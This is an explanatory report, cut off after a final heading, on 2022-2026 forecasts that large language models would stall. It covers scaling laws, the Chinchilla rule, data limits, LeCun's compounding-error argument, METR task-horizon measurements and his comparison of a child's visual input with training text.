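# Forecasts that large language models would stall, 2022 to 2026: the data wall, the pretraining plateau and the autoregressive dead end

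## How language models are trained, and what a stall would mean

Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. A developer trains one by running a very large body of text through a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, and changing those numbers until the network predicts text well. In 2020 researchers found that the predictions improve in a regular way as the network, the text and the computing power grow. AI companies have since announced data centres worth hundreds of billions of dollars. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, these plans suggest that the companies expect the pattern to continue.

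Since 2022, several people who build language models have forecast that the models would stop improving. Some argued that a machine that writes one word at a time can never reason reliably. Others expected human-written text to run out, or the gains from larger training runs to stop justifying their cost. Many of these forecasts concern a single stage of training, but readers have often taken them as forecasts about AI as a whole, so this section explains the stages first.

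### From text to a working system

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are often whole words and otherwise pieces of words. In large samples of English, a token averages about 0.8 words, according to *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), the revised version of a 2022 study from the research organisation Epoch AI. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To write, it picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text. Researchers call this procedure autoregressive.

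Training begins with pretraining, the most general stage. The developer takes a passage, compares the model's probabilities with the token that really came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable, repeating this over trillions of tokens. Nobody has to label the text by hand, because the next token in the passage is the correct answer. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not yet behave like an assistant.

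Developers track pretraining with a number called the loss, or log-perplexity. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model's score for the last word is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to "chocolate" after the first three words. A probability of one half gives 0.69, one tenth gives 2.30, and certainty gives 0. The loss is the average score over a large sample of text, and lower is better. Two losses are comparable only if they come from the same test text, split into tokens in the same way.

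Developers call the steps that follow pretraining post-training. The most important of these for the forecasts is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, the developer's software scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This stage produces reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. According to Raschka, pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training lets it draw on that knowledge, and the software around the model lets it apply the knowledge to a job. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, takes a similar view in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), describing reinforcement learning as a way of drawing out abilities that pretraining has already created.

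The loss does not measure everything that post-training adds. According to Pachocki's own list of caveats, reproduced in Mint's *Explained*, working through a problem in writing drastically raises a model's capability without changing its loss. A developer can therefore release a much better product without changing the base model.

### What a larger training run buys

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained language models ranging from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion. They found that loss follows a power law, falling as model size, data or compute grows, provided the other two are not limiting it. Compute is the arithmetic done in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by a fixed factor. The exponent for compute was about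 −0.05, so ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89.

Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the remaining loss by 11 per cent, so each lowers it by a smaller amount than the one before. Starting from a loss of 6, the first tenfold increase takes off 0.65, the third 0.52 and the sixth 0.37. By then compute has grown a millionfold and the loss has halved. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* gets the same figure from the original graphs and calls the returns extremely diminishing. Kaplan and colleagues found that the trend held at the largest sizes they tried, though they noted that the curve must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

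The scaling law always implied that the loss curve would flatten, so a forecaster who cites the flattening as evidence of a stall still has to show that ability flattens with it. The evidence points the other way. In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024), Sardana, Portes and colleagues trained 47 models and compared the loss of each with its average score on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests. As loss got lower, smaller reductions brought larger gains in accuracy. Their biggest model had only 6 billion parameters, so the result does not settle whether the pattern holds for frontier models, though Pachocki expects it to.

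### The Chinchilla rule

Training compute can go into a larger model or into more text. Passing one token through the network takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, so training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of any increase in compute to make the model larger. With ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times larger, trained on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers followed the advice, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts early flagships such as OpenAI's GPT-3 at one or two training tokens per parameter.

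Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reached a different answer at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, after training more than 400 models. Size and tokens should grow in equal proportion, they found, and most large models of the day had seen far too little text. They put part of the disagreement down to Kaplan and colleagues' use of one fixed training schedule for every model, which distorted the results of shorter runs. One of their three methods fits a formula to the final loss of each run:

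loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The other two terms are the loss added by the model's limited size and by training on a limited number of tokens.

The best split follows from this. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives it by fixing the compute, writing the tokens in terms of the parameters, and finding the model size with the lowest loss. The loss is lowest where αA/N^α equals βB/D^β, the point at which one per cent more parameters and one per cent more tokens would reduce the loss equally. Because α and β are nearly equal, the best ratio is almost the same for every budget, about 20 tokens per parameter.

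Hoffmann and colleagues tested the rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, a model four times the size trained on 300 billion tokens. Using that compute on a smaller model and more data raised the score on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, from 60.0 per cent to 67.6.

The published coefficients had a flaw. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, rebuilt much of the data from a chart in the paper and showed that the fitting software had stopped too early, so that the formula as printed implied about 70 tokens per parameter. Their corrected version agrees with the rule of 20. It also shows what each tenfold increase buys when the developer splits the budget in that ratio:

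| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Training tokens | Predicted loss | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 9 billion | 0.18 trillion | 2.141 | |
| 10^23 | 29 billion | 0.58 trillion | 2.032 | 0.109 |
| 10^24 | 91 billion | 1.8 trillion | 1.960 | 0.072 |
| 10^25 | 289 billion | 5.8 trillion | 1.912 | 0.048 |
| 10^26 | 913 billion | 18 trillion | 1.880 | 0.032 |
| 10^27 | 2.9 trillion | 58 trillion | 1.859 | 0.021 |

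Each step removes about a third of the remaining loss above the floor of 1.817. The experiments behind the formula stopped at about 16 billion parameters, so every row after the first is an extrapolation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment, warns that such laws are local fits whose slopes can change from one regime to another.

Many developers now train on well over 20 tokens per parameter because, as Sardana and colleagues calculated, a smaller model trained for longer costs less overall once enough people use it.

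The token column matters most for the stall forecasts. Under the Chinchilla rule, training with ten times the compute requires 3.2 times the text, compared with 1.8 times under Kaplan and colleagues' advice. The Chinchilla finding led to better models in 2022, but it also made the supply of text a pressing question.

### Three meanings of "stall"

People who forecast a stall have meant at least three different things by it. One is a claim about architecture, that a system which only predicts the next token cannot reach human-level intelligence, however much text and compute its developers give it. Yann LeCun, who founded Meta's AI research laboratory, is its best-known advocate. The claim sets no date for the end of progress, so such a system could get better at programming every year and still never reach human-level intelligence. Developers can also add components that the argument did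 not cover, and then the two sides will disagree about whether the result is still a language model.

The claim about data is that developers will run out of useful human-written text to add, a point often called the data wall. Progress could continue even if this happens. Developers can train on the same text several times, filter it better, turn to images and video, or use synthetic data, meaning text that models have written. Villalobos and colleagues, who made the best-known estimate of how much public text exists, listed synthetic data and better use of existing data among the ways progress might continue.

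The claim about returns is that larger pretraining runs will stop producing noticeably better models even where text is plentiful. OpenAI's record shows that products can keep improving while gains from pretraining pause. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi points out that the loss of the company's base models barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and credits nearly all the progress in that time to post-training and reasoning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published soon afterward, found general-purpose systems substantially more capable than a year before, with notable advances in scientific reasoning and in carrying out tasks autonomously.

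However, that flat stretch does not prove that returns from scaling had vanished. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025) cites Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. The article attributes this to OpenAI's shortage of chips and to researchers finding more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. A scaling law predicts no improvement from scale if training runs don't get larger. Testing whether returns had vanished requires data on both loss and compute, and Raschka regrets that OpenAI published its losses by date rather than by training compute.

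### Grading a forecast

Confusing these claims also leads people to misjudge forecasters. In November 2024, The Intrinsic Perspective's *AI progress has plateaued below GPT-5 level* relied in part on a remark to Reuters by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Sutskever was describing only one stage of training, so later gains from reinforcement learning are strong evidence against the essay's title but hardly any against his remark.

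To grade a forecast fairly, we need to know what the forecaster claimed, by when, on what measure and under what condition. Villalobos and colleagues forecast that, if current trends continued, sometime between 2026 and 2032 developers would be training on datasets about as large as the whole stock of public human text. Anyone can check this forecast. By contrast, "language models will hit a wall" has no date or measure, so no event could refute it.

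Each forecast gets one of five verdicts. It is borne out if events matched it on its own terms, and borne out in part if they matched only one component or only one reasonable reading of it. It has failed if its date passed and its condition held but the predicted event did not happen, or if a system did what the forecaster had said such systems could not do. It is not yet due if its date lies beyond December 2026 or its condition may still come about. The remaining forecasts are too vague to grade. Claims of impossibility are hard to grade because a single counterexample can refute them but no amount of waiting can confirm them, so they stay undecided until a system does the thing in question.

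In this report, a builder is someone who has trained AI systems, or led the people who do, at a company or a university. LeCun and Sutskever are builders, as are François Chollet, who wrote the widely used deep-learning library Keras, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. The analysts at Epoch AI are not, but the report includes their figures on the supply of text because builders repeated them.

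Some AI developers gave odds rather than a yes-or-no forecast. Villalobos and colleagues cite Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who in 2023 gave a 10 per cent chance that scaling would stagnate for lack of data. Neither outcome could prove that estimate wrong, so this report does not score it. The estimate shows that the head of a leading laboratory took the data wall seriously but thought it unlikely.

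## LeCun's argument that errors compound with every token

Yann LeCun has presented a well-known mathematical version of the claim about architecture in talks since 2023. Each token a language model writes carries a small risk of going wrong, he argues, and over a long answer these risks accumulate until failure is almost certain. If he is right, more text and compute can postpone the failure but not prevent it.

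### How the argument developed

Before using this arithmetic, LeCun (2022) gave two other reasons, in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, for doubting that larger language models would lead to human-level AI. He argued that predicting tokens works for text but poorly for video, because nobody can list every possible next frame and give each a probability. He also argued that the models' reasoning is very limited, because they cannot weigh several interpretations of a situation or search for the best course of action. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026), a post by a Stanford researcher, credits the formula to LeCun's paper, but the paper's discussion of scaling does not contain it.

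The formula was on the slides LeCun used to open a 2023 debate at New York University on whether language models need sensory grounding. He summarised it in a series of posts, which the Japanese wiki page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("Autoregressive LLMs always make mistakes") reproduces. He pictured every possible answer as a path through a branching tree, with the correct answers forming a smaller tree inside it. Each new token has some probability, e, of taking the answer outside the smaller tree. He wrote that training can make e smaller but cannot eliminate the problem, and that solving it would require models that are equally fluent but not autoregressive.

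LeCun described autoregressive models as doomed in his 2023 slides and kept the word in later talks. In *Objective-Driven AI*, his slides for a January 2024 lecture at the University of Washington, he wrote "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed" and called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)" (LeCun, 2024).

The slide did not say that the calculation treats errors at different tokens as independent. LeCun called this "a very strong assumption" a few weeks later in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, according to the transcript in *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*. By September 2025, when he gave a seminar at New York University, the slide's formula came with the words "assuming independence of errors", the trade news site PPC Land reported. LeCun still called the models doomed and the problem not fixable.

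### What the formula implies

Suppose that when the text so far is acceptable, the next token keeps it acceptable with probability 1 − e. If that probability is the same at every position and does not depend on what happened earlier, the text is still acceptable after two tokens with probability (1 − e)², and after n tokens with probability (1 − e)^n.

If the error rate is one token in a thousand, a 1,000-token answer (about 800 words) stays acceptable with probability 0.999^1,000, or about 37 per cent. At 10,000 tokens the probability is about 0.005 per cent, or one in 22,000.

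| Error rate per token (e) | Chance that 1,000 tokens are all acceptable | Chance that 10,000 tokens are all acceptable | Length at which half of answers fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004% | effectively zero | 69 tokens |
| 0.1% | 37% | 0.005% | 693 tokens |
| 0.05% | 61% | 0.7% | 1,386 tokens |
| 0.01% | 90% | 37% | 6,931 tokens |
| 0.001% | 99% | 90% | 69,314 tokens |

When e is small, the result depends almost entirely on e multiplied by n. Halving the error rate therefore only doubles the length that a model can manage at a given reliability. The last column is roughly 0.69 divided by e, which Miranda calls the half-life. High reliability over long texts requires a very low error rate, about one bad token in a million for 99 per cent of 10,000-token answers to be acceptable.

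The formula rules out only error-free output of unlimited length, which nobody needs. It sets no lower limit on the error rate e, and the usable length, about 1/e tokens, doubles each time developers halve e. Miranda (2026), in the draft post *Why Energy-Based Models?*, suggests that the big laboratories used more and better data, more compute and heavy post-training to push e down until the usable length exceeded what most users wanted. He does not measure e, and his evidence is circumstantial. In 2022 a person had to supervise practically every step a model took, and by 2026 long unsupervised runs were routine.

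LeCun told Fridman that developers can collect the questions people usually ask, perhaps 80 per cent of the total, and train the model to answer those well. He expected training to fall short on the rest, because they are too varied for any training set to cover, and he said a prompt unlike anything in training would produce nonsense. So e may be tiny for ordinary requests and large for strange ones. This worry is reasonable, but it concerns unfamiliar questions rather than long answers, since a short answer to a strange question would be wrong too.

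### Errors that a model can correct

Under the formula, one wrong token makes the whole answer wrong. Miranda instead proposes a model with two states, on track and off track, in which an answer that has gone off track has some chance of recovering at each later token.

If the model goes off track with probability 0.001 per token, as before, but returns with probability 0.02, it writes on average 1,000 tokens before going wrong and 50 more before recovering. In the long run it is on track 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.001), or about 95 per cent, of the time. This modest ability to correct errors removes the exponential decay. The model's chance of being on track is about 95 per cent at both 1,000 and 10,000 tokens, where LeCun's formula gives 37 per cent and 0.005 per cent.

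The 95 per cent is the chance that the text is on track at the end, even if it contained mistakes along the way. Those mistakes hardly matter in a maths problem, where only the final answer counts. They can matter a great deal for a system acting in the world, because a model that deletes the wrong files cannot always get them back by noticing. If one error in a hundred is permanent, exponential decay returns at about a hundredth of the original speed. Half of all runs would then hit a permanent error within roughly 70,000 tokens, compared with 700 if every error were permanent. Errors can therefore still compound when a model recovers from most of them, but the relevant e is the rate of errors it fails to repair, which can be far lower than the rate at which it makes them.

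Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, tested whether a model can recover from an error. He gave a small Llama 3 model from Meta the opening "Mark Zuckerberg is the CEO of Apple" and let it continue. The model wrote that this was not true and named Facebook instead. In other attempts it carried on with the false premise, and he found it stricter about accuracy when the prompt introduced the sentence as a factual statement. These trials of one sentence are too few to estimate a recovery rate, but they show that a model can recover without special training.

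Reasoning models are a sharper test of the argument. LeCun told Fridman that a language model cannot think harder about a hard question, because it uses the same amount of computation on every token. It can use more computation only by writing more tokens, which is what reasoning models do. Under the formula that assumes no recovery from errors, the extra length should make the answer worse.

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, trained an existing 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 worked solutions. Whenever the model tried to stop thinking and answer, their software blocked the ending and added the word "Wait", which made it continue. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 50 per cent to 57 per cent. That is only two more correct answers out of 30, so the size of the gain is not reliable. But the paper reports that the extra writing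 often led the model to fix a wrong step, which LeCun's formula does not allow for.

Models also sometimes fail to recover from errors, which favours LeCun's argument. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025), Yang, Lee and colleagues inserted bad material into models' working, including irrelevant passages and reasoning that led to a wrong answer. When asked to judge such passages, the models usually recognised them as unhelpful. When the same passages appeared in their own working, they tended to continue from them, and their scores dropped significantly. Larger models were sometimes worse than smaller ones at recovering from short irrelevant passages. A model's correction rate therefore depends on the kind of error, and some errors are hard for it to notice in its own working.

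### Uneven risk and many right answers

The formula gives every token the same risk of error, but most tokens are easy to predict. A competent model is very unlikely to go wrong after "the United States of", whereas its choice of method in a proof can determine whether the rest succeeds. Arbuzov, Shvets and Beir (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reviewed earlier research and concluded that errors are concentrated in "key tokens", which they estimate make up 5 to 10 per cent of a text. They replace LeCun's single error rate, e, with a higher rate for key tokens and a much lower one for the rest.

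*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that a minority of tokens largely determines how an answer turns out. The team had a Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba solve competition maths problems and measured its uncertainty at each token by entropy, which is near zero when the model is almost sure what comes next. More than half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and only a fifth had one above 0.67. The team then ran reinforcement learning in which only the most uncertain fifth of tokens affected the update, and the resulting models did as well as or better than models trained on all the tokens. Uncertainty is not the same as error, however, since a model can be sure and wrong.

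Concentrating the risk in a few tokens does not by itself make long answers reliable. If a tenth of the tokens carry all the risk, at 1 per cent each, then a 1,000-token answer has 100 risky tokens and avoids error with probability 0.99^100, which is again about 37 per cent. Concentration helps only if the number of risky tokens grows more slowly than the length of the answer, or if developers can find those tokens and devote extra effort to them.

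Dependence between errors changes the arithmetic more. If a model misreads a question and writes ten wrong tokens as a result, counting wrong tokens gives ten errors for one failure. If errors always come in tens, an average rate of 0.001 per token means only 0.0001 separate failures per token, and a 1,000-token answer has no errors about 90 per cent of the time instead of 37. Estimating e from a simple count of wrong tokens therefore makes long answers look much less reliable than they are.

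Most requests have many correct answers, but LeCun's argument also assumes that there are few. A programmer can name a variable in any number of ways, and a summary can begin with any of several sentences. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026), a working paper from the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore, accounts for this by measuring how far a text has drifted from the target with a distance that the user can choose to suit the task. If the distance measures exact wording, any different token counts as an error. If it measures meaning, a paraphrase counts as no drift, and an error occurs only when the text has taken on a meaning from which the model cannot get back to the right one. Errors in meaning are much rarer than differences in wording, and they are the ones users care about.

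In some tasks, such as long multiplication, a single wrong digit makes the answer wrong. LeCun's slide cites *Faith and Fate* (2023), in which Dziri, Lu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to multiply whole numbers. The model got 59 per cent right when both numbers had three digits, and about 4 per cent when both had four. The longer problem has more intermediate steps, and each must be right. Miranda takes the study as evidence that performance collapses as the number of steps that build on one another grows, not with the number of tokens as such.

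### Voting, and a task of a million steps

A developer can also cut the error rate without improving the model, by asking it several times and taking the most common answer. Suppose each try at a step is wrong 1 per cent of the time and the tries are independent. A majority of three is wrong if exactly two tries fail or if all three do:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

So three tries cut the error rate to 0.03 per cent, which triples the work but makes the usable length about 34 times longer. Five tries cut the rate to about 0.001 per cent. Each added pair of votes cuts the error by a large factor, whereas a longer task raises it only in proportion to its length, so a modest number of votes can be enough for a very long task.

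Voting corrects fewer errors when the tries are not independent. If the model misunderstands a step in the same way every time, all three tries agree on the wrong answer. If half of the 1 per cent error rate comes from random slips and half from fixed misunderstandings, three votes still leave an error rate of about 0.5 per cent, and extra votes bring it no lower. Correcting the fixed errors requires an outside check, such as a test that runs the code or a program that checks a proof. Miranda therefore argues that the useful comparison is between autoregressive models with and without a checker.

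Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied voting to an extreme case in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*: the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs. The player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that went wrong once in a thousand moves would make about a thousand mistakes, and under LeCun's formula its chance of finishing without an error would be practically zero.

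They used a separate model call for each move, giving it the current position and the rule for choosing moves but none of the earlier history. For every move, they sampled answers until one led every other by three votes. They also threw away answers that were unusually long or badly formatted, on the theory that these flaws tend to accompany wrong moves. The system, running on OpenAI's small GPT-4.1-mini, finished the puzzle without an error.

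If one try in a thousand is wrong, and always wrong in the same way, the wrong move takes a three-vote lead about once in a billion moves. Across a million moves, the chance of any error is then roughly one in a thousand. At an error rate of 1 per cent, the chance of a run without errors falls to about a third, so even with voting the model has to be accurate at each step.

The result shows that a system built from autoregressive models can be right a million times in a row, but not that such systems can do every long job. The researchers told the model which rule to follow, every step had one correct answer, and the position of the disks on the pegs contained everything needed for the next move. Writing a large program is harder to divide into steps like these, because a poor early decision may look sensible until much later.

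LeCun can also point to the amount of computation. A lead of three votes takes at least three calls per move, so the puzzle required more than three million calls to the model. He objects that searching over text is wasteful because tokens are separate items, so a program has to write out candidates and throw most of them away to find a better answer. In the 2022 paper he preferred search over continuous quantities, where calculus indicates which direction improves the result. He described such a system to Fridman. One network would score how well an answer suits a question, a search would adjust an abstract representation of the answer until the score was good, and a simple autoregressive model would then turn that representation into words.

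That design has its own problems. Miranda notes that an autoregressive model produces probabilities by dividing its scores by a total over the vocabulary, once per token. A model that scores whole sequences would need a total over every possible sequence. For ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, the first model adds up 500,000 terms and the second about 10^47. LeCun avoids the larger sum by using raw scores instead of probabilities, but developers then have to train the model in some other way. Sawtell-Rickson adds that a system that plans by imagining future states of the world will also be slightly wrong at each imagined step, so its errors build up too. LeCun's answer is to plan at several levels of detail, so that a trip from New York to Paris takes a few large steps instead of millions of small ones. He told Fridman that nobody yet knew how to train a system to do that.

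### The evidence that failure does compound

Majumdar supports LeCun's argument with theory. A model learns from text that people wrote, but when it writes, it continues from its own text. After a mistake, that text is unlike what it trained on, so another mistake becomes more likely. Majumdar derives a probability of failure that approaches certainty exponentially with length, or faster once this drift sets in. The derivation in the working paper has a slip, because it assumes an error rate of at most some value when the conclusion needs a rate of at least that value. With the condition reversed, the bound follows for errors that the model does not repair. Majumdar also argues that checks during the writing can slow the fall in the chance of success if the task lets someone verify each part as it is written.

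The strongest evidence comes from measurements of real systems. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task they can handle. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The researchers collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, and recorded or estimated how long each takes a skilled person. They then ran AI agents on the same tasks. An agent is a language model with software that lets it run commands and see the results. For each model, the researchers fitted a curve of success against human time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

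In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord found that a simple model roughly fits these data. It assumes that each agent has a constant chance of failing for every minute the task would take a person. Success then falls exponentially with task length, and the 50 per cent time horizon is the agent's half-life. Ord suggests this is because longer tasks contain more subtasks, and failing any one of them means failing the whole task.

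This has the same form as LeCun's formula, with minutes of human work in place of tokens. If the success rate halves with every half-life, an agent reaches 80 per cent success only on tasks about a third as long as its 50 per cent horizon, and 99 per cent only on tasks about one-seventieth as long. An agent with a 16-hour horizon would therefore reach 80 per cent on tasks of about 5 hours and 99 per cent on tasks of about 14 minutes.

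Ord's fit covers only one set of research and engineering tasks, and a constant failure rate could have causes other than compounding. The agents in the data write many thousands of tokens, run tests and fix some of their mistakes. The fitted rate therefore describes the failures that remain, which is the quantity that matters in the recovery model above. Ord's result is evidence for exponential decay, but it gives little information about how often a single token is wrong.

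### How fast the failure rate has fallen

LeCun said the problem could not be fixed without a major redesign, so how fast the failure rate falls matters as much as the shape of the curve. METR's series of horizons is the best long record. The figures in the last column below are calculated from those horizons using Ord's model and are not separate measurements.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | Implied chance of failure per minute of human work |
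|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 18% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 1.1% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 0.32% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 0.22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 0.10% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (evaluated) | at least 16 hours | at most 0.07% |

The first four horizons come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which introduced a revised set of tasks. Anthropic gives the figure for Opus 4.6 in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), and METR gives the one for Mythos Preview in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026). The horizon grew at least 270-fold in three years, or about eight doublings.

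Estimates differ on how quickly the length of task that models can complete is growing. In January 2026 METR put the doubling time at 89 days since 2024, against about 196 days over the whole series since 2019. The UK AI Security Institute later estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for the length of task that models complete 80 per cent of the time. Compounding errors do more harm at this stricter standard of reliability, but task length is growing quickly there too.

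METR attaches several warnings to the numbers, though none comes close to cancelling a 270-fold gain. A correction it made in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent, so the GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rows are probably somewhat high. Its tasks are too short to measure the best models precisely, and it calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. It described the figures it published in June 2026 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust. A horizon of 16 hours refers to success half the time on self-contained tasks with a clear way to score the result, so it does not mean that a model can do any two days of office work.

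These gains came from models that still write one token at a time. Developers achieved them through better pretraining, reinforcement learning on long problems and software that lets a model test its own work. LeCun was right that none of this reduces the error rate to zero.

### Verdicts

The formula is partly right. Its algebra is correct if its assumptions hold, and Ord found that the success rate of real agents fell roughly exponentially as tasks got longer. But it doesn't accurately describe how models write, because the risk of error varies from token to token, many different answers are acceptable, and models repair some of their mistakes. LeCun himself called the independence of errors a strong assumption and accepted that training lowers e, so his view was more accurate than the slide alone suggests.

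LeCun's "doomed" is too vague to grade because he gave no date or measure, and "without a major redesign" leaves it unclear which systems he meant. *Summary of Yann LeCun’s talk at Northeastern* (2023), a listener's notes, adds that a planner or a chain of thought (written-out working) on top of a language model could solve the problem. It is unclear whether that was LeCun's view or the listener's. If written-out working counts as a redesign, the reasoning models that arrived in 2024 fall outside the forecast. If it does not, and "doomed" meant that compounding errors would keep these systems from doing long tasks, the forecast has failed.

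## LeCun and Sutton on what text alone cannot teach

LeCun's other argument, which he was making before he used the compounding-error formula, would apply even to a language model that wrote without errors. He thinks a system that learns only from text will never learn how the physical world works, because text holds too little information about it. Richard Sutton also thinks language models learn from the wrong material, but his objection is that they copy people instead of learning from the results of their own actions.

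### LeCun's statements and their dates

In a January 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, LeCun asked why a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours when a car with millions of hours of simulated practice cannot. He attributed the difference to background knowledge, which babies pick up in their first months, mostly by watching. A new driver beside a cliff already knows what will happen if she turns the wheel towards the edge, whereas a reinforcement learning system with no model of the world would have to go over the cliff thousands of times to find out.

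People remember the interview for a simpler example. If someone puts an object on a table and pushes the table, the object moves with it. LeCun believed that no text in the world explained this, so a language model would never learn it, not even a "GPT-5000".

On 4 February 2023, LeCun (2023) wrote on Twitter, *On the highway towards Human-Level AI, Large Language Model is an off-ramp*. In Upcarta's copy of the thread, he limits the remark to models that only react by predicting the next word, which he thought could neither plan nor reason. He added that pretrained transformers, the type of network behind language models, were clearly part of the solution, inside a larger system that can plan and learn a model of reality. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he used the off-ramp image again and admitted that the models' performance had surprised people in the field, including him.

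In May 2024, at the Paris technology fair VivaTech, LeCun advised students to work on systems that overcome the limits of language models, which he said were "in the hands of large companies", according to VentureBeat. He then explained on X that he was in effect asking students to compete with him. The Decoder reports that he still called the models useful. Advice about where a student can contribute would be sound even if language models kept improving for years. He later told an audience, according to HEC Paris, "If you are interested in human-level AI, don't work on LLMs!"

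At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, LeCun gave the language model approach a shelf life of "probably three to five years" and said that within five years nobody in their right mind would use such models, according to the transcript of the Forum's *Debating Technology*. The transcript is rough and garbles the end of that sentence. AIwire's *Meta’s Chief AI Scientist Yann LeCun Questions the Longevity of Current GenAI* (2025) gives the ending as "at least not as the central component of an AI system", which makes the claim much weaker. Later in the session he said, without that qualification, that the models would not be with us in five years.

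He also named four abilities that language models lacked: understanding the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and complex planning. He expected a new kind of system to have them within the same three to five years, if his team's research went to plan.

### Sixteen thousand hours of looking

At Davos LeCun also compared a model's training text with what a child sees by the age of four. The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. Each optic nerve has about a million fibres, and he assumed that each fibre carries one byte a second, or 2 MB a second for both eyes. For the model he took 20 or 30 trillion tokens at three bytes each:

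16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 MB ≈ 115 TB

20 to 30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes = 60 to 90 TB

LeCun rounded both totals to 10^14 bytes, or 100 TB. His estimate that a person would need several hundred thousand years to read the text is about right. At 0.8 words per token, reading 30 trillion tokens at 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would take roughly 550,000 years. Since a child takes in as many bytes in four years, he concluded that training on text alone would never produce human-level AI.

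The child's total depends on the rate LeCun assumed for each fibre. In lectures in early 2024 he used a rate ten times higher and said that a child had seen 50 times as much data as the biggest models. With the lower rate and the larger training sets of 2025, the child has seen only 1.3 to 1.9 times as much.

Bytes are also a poor measure of information, because much of what reaches the eye is repetitive. A child looking around a kitchen sees almost the same thing from one moment to the next. Text is repetitive too, but we can estimate how much, because a model's loss measures how far it could compress the text. A loss of 1.9, typical of the larger models in the Chinchilla table above, is 1.9 / ln 2, or about 2.7 bits per token. At that rate the 60 to 90 TB of text would shrink to between 7 and 10 TB. The child's 115 TB would then hold more information than the text only if it could not be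 compressed by more than a factor of 11 to 17. Nobody has measured how far four years of a child's vision can be compressed, but ordinary video software often compresses footage by far more than that.

Redundancy can be useful, though, because a system that learns by predicting one part of its input from another needs the parts to be related. It would learn nothing from random noise. The number of bytes is therefore a poor measure by itself, because what matters is how much useful structure they contain. LeCun's own research rests on this point. He wants a system to ignore most of the detail in a video, such as the exact movement of every leaf, because nobody can predict it and it rarely matters. If most of the 115 TB is detail that a good learner should throw away, the total is weak evidence that vision teaches more than text.

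Children also learn basic physics long before they have seen 115 TB. LeCun says they understand gravity and object permanence within a few months. At the average rate, they would see about 7 TB in three months, and probably less because newborns sleep more than older children. Children born blind receive none of this visual data and still learn that objects fall and that pushing a table also moves the things on it. LeCun mentioned touch as their way of learning this, but gave no figure for it. The comparison therefore shows that children learn physics efficiently from their senses, but not that text lacks the information.

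### From the pushed table to the dishwasher

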